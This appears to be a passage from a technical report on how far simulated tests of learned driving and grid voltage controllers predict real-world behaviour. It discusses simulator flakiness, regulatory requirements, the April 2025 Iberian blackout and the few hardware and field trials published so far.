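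The same test can pass on one run and fail on the next in a single simulator, although nothing has changed. Programmers call such a test flaky. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, found that about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA may be flaky, according to a summary in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). The summary mentions software bugs and the rendering engine as causes. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, also found that flaky results were common in two open-source simulators. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), only 1% to 5% of test cases were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure, and the researchers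 discarded them.

Flaky tests can make an attack look effective when it is not. Suppose a car leaves its lane in 5% of repeated runs without any attack. A search that tries 20 harmless changes to the measurements will record at least one departure 64% of the time. Researchers can guard against this by repeating each apparent success several times, with and without the attack.

### What regulators ask of a simulation

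Vehicle regulators accept simulation as evidence, but only from manufacturers who can justify trusting it. The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, list five properties of a simulation for the manufacturer to assess:

- capability: what it can represent, and the risks of using it
- accuracy: how well it reproduces measured data
- correctness: whether its data and algorithms are sound
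- usability: what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: whether it suits the system and the conditions in which the system will operate

A program can solve the kinematic bicycle model without error and still predict the wrong position for a fast car, as Kong and colleagues found on their test track. Checking that a simulator solves its equations correctly therefore doesn't show that it accurately predicts a real car's motion. Many of the lane-keeping benchmarks described earlier include no measurements from a real vehicle, so they provide no evidence of that accuracy.

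UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping in cars that drive without constant supervision. A manufacturer that uses simulation must show that the tool is valid for the scenario and compare the simulated results with physical tests. The car must keep its lane on a test track for at least five minutes at a time, including when it follows a vehicle that swerves within the lane and when another vehicle drives close beside it. It is also tested in real traffic. WP.29, the UN forum that sets vehicle rules, was due to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems.

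Track and road tests can't replace simulation because they can't cover thousands of dangerous variations. A track test can confirm that the simulator was accurate in a few situations, which makes its results for similar ones more believable, and a road test can reveal situations that nobody had thought of simulating.

In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues call for measurable criteria for how large a difference between simulation and reality is acceptable for a particular claim. They suggest collecting pairs of simulated and physical runs and reporting both false confidence, where the controller passes in simulation but fails in the physical run, and false alarms, where the reverse happens. A small timing error may not matter in most runs but could change the result when a car is close to its limit.

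A separate rule, UN Regulation 155, covers attacks and requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. It does not set a standard test with a perturbation budget, so vehicle approval does not directly depend on a benchmark's worst-case reward.

### Estimating an accident rate from road miles

To estimate a crash rate from real traffic, researchers divide the number of crashes by the distance driven and calculate a confidence interval to allow for chance. If Waymo's robotaxis had been in 100 injury crashes (an invented number) over their first 200 million driverless miles, the rate would be 0.5 per million miles, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.41 to 0.61.

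Deaths are so rare that even this distance is barely enough. The American rate is roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have about two or three fatal accidents in 200 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had had none, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit at 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. Lowering the limit to 1.2 would take about 250 million miles without a death.

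A fair comparison with human drivers also requires a human crash rate for the same kinds of road and the same definition of a crash. City streets and motorways have different accident rates, and people often don't report minor crashes, while a robotaxi records all of them. The software also changes over the years, so part of the mileage comes from earlier versions. After an update, the company has to judge how much of the old record still applies, and simulation is one of the main ways to compare the two versions before the new one has driven many miles.

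## Does a simulated voltage-control result hold for a real grid?

Researchers have tested lane-keeping networks on small robot cars, but they have rarely tried learned voltage controllers on physical equipment. Nearly all the voltage results in the earlier sections come from simulators whose lines, meters and devices behave exactly as specified. A real grid may differ in all three. Most of these simulators also leave out the protective equipment that disconnects power plants from a real grid when the voltage goes too high.

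### Wrong line data

Gao and Yu write that most electric utilities don't have accurate values for the impedance (resistance R and reactance X) of their local lines, and therefore can't build an accurate simulator for training.

The two-bus network shows what such an error does. Solar panels at full output raise the voltage to 1.06 p.u., and the limit is 1.05. Suppose a controller learned on a model with R = 0.06 and X = 0.04. To keep line losses low, it absorbs just enough reactive power to get under the limit, with Q = −0.3. The result on the real line depends on the true values:

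| True line | Voltage before the command | Voltage after the command |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the model | 1.060 | 1.048 |
| Reactance 20% lower | 1.060 | 1.0504 |
| Reactance 50% lower | 1.060 | 1.054 |
| Resistance 20% higher | 1.072 | 1.060 |

If the real grid's reactance is 20% below the model's, the controller's command leaves the voltage just above the limit. A 20% error in resistance shifts the voltage five times as far, because resistance determines how much the panels' output raises the voltage.

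A controller that measures the voltage can correct much of the error. In the second case it measures 1.0504 instead of 1.048, absorbs a little more reactive power and reaches 1.0485 at the next step. This works only if the model is roughly right. If the true reactance is more than twice the assumed value, a controller that corrects the whole error at once overshoots by more at each step. A controller that receives no voltage readings, like the one in Gao and Yu's dataset, can't detect the error at all.

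Wrong data also weaken safety checks. During training, Akter and Nazaripouya test each action in a power-flow simulation and change it if the simulation shows a breach. If that simulation used the faulty model in this example, it would predict 1.048 p.u. and the command would be left unchanged.

### Late readings, competing devices and wear

According to Gao and Yu, smart meters cover only part of most local networks, and the readings usually arrive at the end of the day because communication links are slow. A controller may therefore have only substation measurements. If one branch exports one unit of solar power while another consumes one unit, the substation measures almost no power, just as it would at night with no demand. But the voltage at the solar panels' bus may be 1.06 p.u. in the first case and 1 p.u. in the second.

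In Gao and Yu's tests, the controllers outscored the conventional rules even though they received only the substation's power readings, the device positions and the time. But the simulator calculated their reward every half hour from voltages across the network, and a real utility might not have those measurements until the evening. The controllers also took about ten days to overtake the rules, and customers on a real network would have had worse voltages during that time.

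Other controllers may work against a learned one. A tap changer in these networks shifts the voltage by 0.00625 p.u. per position. Suppose the learned controller lowers the voltage by 0.012 p.u., and a tap changer with its own control then moves up two positions to return the voltage to its target. The voltage ends up roughly where it started, with more current in the line and more wear on the tap changer. A simulator in which one controller commands every device can't produce this conflict.

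Benchmarks rarely include equipment wear except as a small penalty. *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a controller's tap-changer use depends on its reward. On a 200-bus grid, one controller averaged 16.2 tap-changer actions per test case. The average fell to 10.6 when the researchers added a bonus for every device left unchanged.

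### Training on a faulty model

Shi and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong line data directly. Several of them work for ISO New England, which runs the high-voltage grid in six American states. They ran all the tests in simulation, despite the paper's title.

Researchers trained controllers on grid models with an 8% impedance error on one line, a 20% error on one line, or random errors of up to 20% either way on every line, then tested them on the correct model. On the 200-bus grid, these controllers corrected voltage breaches almost as quickly as one trained on accurate data, usually in a single step. The errors hurt their ability to reduce line losses more than their ability to correct voltage.

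This is encouraging, but the test was mild. The study's controllers set target voltages for generators, and a generator set to 1.02 p.u. holds that voltage, within its capacity, whatever the reactance of the nearby lines. An inverter that receives a fixed reactive-power command has no such feedback. Random errors also partly cancel. Across ten similar lines in series, independent errors of up to 20% typically produce an error of less than 4% in the total reactance. If a database lists the wrong cable type for a whole district, the errors all have the same sign and do not cancel.

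In the same study, Shi and colleagues also tested changes in the network's layout. They trained a controller on 20 selected line outages in a simplified model of the New England grid with about 1,200 buses. They then tested it on 10 new outages in 5,000 scenarios, and it corrected every voltage breach in one step. However, the 5,000 scenarios are variations on only 10 outages, and if each outage counts as one independent trial, the result is compatible with failure on up to 26% of new outages. None of these tests included false measurements.

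### The blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power after a rapid rise in voltage. The blackout is well documented, so the simulators can be compared with it. It is not evidence for or against learned controllers, because they played no part in it.

ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout of 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes it as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first of its kind. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the times of the main disconnections, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* adds details of the panel's findings.

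In the half hour before the collapse, power on the grid oscillated twice. Operators damped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. By 12:32, it had settled below 420 kilovolts, or 1.05 p.u. on the 400-kilovolt grid. It then rose again:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltages rise at many points. Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
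| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | The grid loses 727 MW of solar generation near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
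| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

The three groups of disconnections removed about 2,000 MW in 21 seconds. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that the panel could not establish what caused most of the later disconnections.

Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When a plant cut its output or disconnected, it absorbed less reactive power, which raised the voltage further and pushed other plants towards disconnection.

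Other forms of voltage control were too weak or too slow. Several large conventional generators reached the required reactive output less than 75% of the time. Operators also had shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, but had to connect them manually. At 12:32, only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations briefly lowered the voltage.

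Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts (1.0875 p.u.) at times. That left little margin, because generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Some plants were set to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules permitted, and some disconnected without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass.

The emergency plans worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. They were meant mainly for generation shortages, when disconnecting customers helps restore the balance between supply and demand. In simulations, the panel found that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, from heavy spinning generators, would not have kept the Spanish and Portuguese grids synchronized with the rest of Europe's.

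### Which parts a steady-state simulator could represent

The 27 seconds from the first large disconnection to the last fit easily between two steps of the simulators described earlier, which advance by three minutes to an hour at a time. These simulators could represent some parts of the event and not others:

| Part of the blackout | Could an hourly or five-minute steady-state simulator represent it? |
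|---|---|
| Changing solar output, exports and number of generators in service | Yes, if the data files include them |
| Plants at a fixed power factor | Yes, with a rule that ties reactive power to output |
| Shunt reactors | Yes, as on or off, but not the time operators need to switch them |
| Oscillations lasting about 1.6 and 5 seconds per cycle | No |
| Disconnections at high voltage | Partly, with an added rule that removes a plant and solves the network again |
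| Loss of step with the rest of Europe | No |

The added rule for disconnections would show whether one disconnection leads to another, but not how quickly. Without the rule, a controller learns to underestimate the danger of high voltage. PowerGym's penalty for a bus at 1.0875 p.u. is less than four times its penalty for one at 1.06 p.u., even though some plants in Spain no longer had to stay connected at 1.0875 p.u.

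The effect of a disconnection also depends on the type of network. In the two-bus network, which has more resistance than reactance, disconnecting the panels lowers the voltage. If they are exporting one unit of power and absorbing half a unit of reactive power, the voltage falls from 1.04 to 1 p.u. High-voltage lines have far more reactance than resistance, so a disconnection can raise the voltage. With R = 0.01 and X = 0.1, losing a plant that supplies one unit of power and absorbs 0.2 units of reactive power raises it by 0.01 p.u. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines also produce reactive power, which this formula omits. A benchmark on a local network could therefore include disconnections and still never produce a cascade like the Spanish one.

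A learned controller that acted every five minutes would have been too slow for those last seconds. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) similarly notes that the software that helps operators assess the grid often runs every five or ten minutes, so rapid switching can outpace it. Spanish operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. The electricity companies Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power plants in Spain, paid for the review.

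The expert panel recommends automatic switching of shunt reactors and renewable plants that respond to voltage. Conventional controllers can do both.

### Tests with real equipment

Power hardware-in-the-loop testing is a step between simulation and a field trial, in which real power equipment exchanges current with a simulated grid. *Reactive Power Control of a Converter in a Hardware-Based Environment* (2022), from the German Aerospace Center, describes such a test of a controller trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers simulated a 400-volt network and recreated one of its ten connection points with two 30-kVA power amplifiers. One amplifier reproduced the grid voltage, and the other acted as the inverter. Once a second, the controller chose how much reactive power the inverter should supply or absorb. The goal was to keep the voltage within 0.5% of nominal.

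The equipment behaved differently from the software model in two ways:

- It needed about 50% more reactive power to bring the voltage to nominal. In the two-bus example, a reactance one-third below the model's value would have the same effect. The researchers attribute the difference to capacitors inside the amplifiers.
- After a change in power output, the voltage responded in about 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5. The controller could therefore make several decisions before it measured the effect of a change.

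The researchers trained one controller in software and another on the hardware, for almost three hours each, then tested each for 33 minutes in the setting where it had trained. The software controller always chose reactive power that suited the 0.5% band. The hardware controller sometimes missed the band, especially when the inverter was feeding in little power. The ordinary 10% limits were never at risk, so these misses were not safety violations.

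Each controller was tested in the same environment it was trained in, so the experiment doesn't show how well a controller trained in simulation would work on the hardware. The paper reports no attack, fallback controller or comparison with droop control.

*Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained controllers in one simulator of a 123-node network, then connected them to a second simulator that runs in real time and includes adversarial scenarios. This test can reveal timing and communication problems. But the generators and inverters were identical in both simulators, so the test excludes the modelling errors that a transfer to a real grid would expose.

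*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes a prototype that ran in a control centre at the Chinese utility Jiangsu Electric Power. The software exchanged data with the centre's management system every five minutes and computed settings to control voltage and line losses in under 20 milliseconds. The evidence for its performance comes from numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid. These studies use realistic data but do not measure what happens after a device carries out a command.

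The field trials with measured voltages use other kinds of AI, or their reports don't specify the method. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes an "AI-driven" controller that coordinates inverters and batteries, but doesn't say that it uses reinforcement learning. Sandia's researchers ran hardware-in-the-loop tests with late messages and slow data links, then tried the controller at a wind research site and a university microgrid, both in Lubbock, Texas.

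They ran the system for one day with the controller and one day without it. Voltage there is usually about 5% too high, and the controller brought it closer to its target. Sandia gives no figure for the improvement, and two days may differ in weather and demand. Switching the controller on and off over several weeks would separate its effect from the weather. Sandia mentions neither a fallback controller nor the results of any simulated attack, although it lists resilience to deliberate disruption among the system's purposes.

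*A Data-Driven Voltage Control Strategy for Distribution Grids With Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) reports 99% voltage regulation on a laboratory test bed, using a method designed for a real local network. The Japanese system in Nagano has operated for much longer than any of these trials, but its developers did not use reinforcement learning.

There is therefore little published evidence from real grids, and none of it comes from attack tests. Pan and colleagues argue that an algorithm that does well on PowerZooJax has the potential to handle real problems, but only trials on physical grids can confirm this.

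### What a new controller has to satisfy

The rules depend on where the controller acts. In the United States and most of Canada, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets binding standards for the high-voltage grid. Its VAR-002 standard requires generators to run with automatic voltage control on, unless the grid operator instructs or permits otherwise. A generator's owner therefore can't simply replace this control with a neural network.

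NERC has also published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations, which treats AI mainly as support for human operators. The paper is guidance and sets no pass mark for robustness. NERC's standards generally don't cover local distribution networks, where most of the voltage benchmarks in this report are set.

IEEE 1547 is the main American technical standard for solar inverters and batteries on local networks, and state regulators and utilities can make it binding. The 2018 edition requires inverters in its higher performance class to be able to supply or absorb reactive power up to 44% of their rating. They must also offer a voltage-response curve, a form of droop control. With the default curve, an inverter neither supplies nor absorbs reactive power between 0.98 and 1.02 p.u. Above that range, it absorbs more as voltage rises, reaching the full 44% at 1.08 p.u.

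In the two-bus network, where the inverter's rating is 1.2 times the panels' output, this default curve would bring the voltage down from 1.06 to just under 1.05 p.u. It is therefore a useful baseline for learned controllers. But the standard's default mode is a fixed power factor, so the curve applies only if the utility selects it. Inverters must also disconnect within 0.16 seconds when the voltage reaches 1.2 p.u., whatever a learned controller commands. Certification tests the inverter's own functions, so it doesn't show that a neural network sending it commands is safe.

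The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing the electricity supply. A voltage controller that prevents dangerous voltages is more likely to qualify than one that only reduces line losses.

For a high-risk system, the developer must manage risks, document the system, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The system must also be suitably accurate, robust and secure, with protection where appropriate against inputs designed to make the model fail. Observation attacks use such inputs, but the Act sets no perturbation budget or maximum violation rate. For critical infrastructure, the developer normally does the conformity assessment itself. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.
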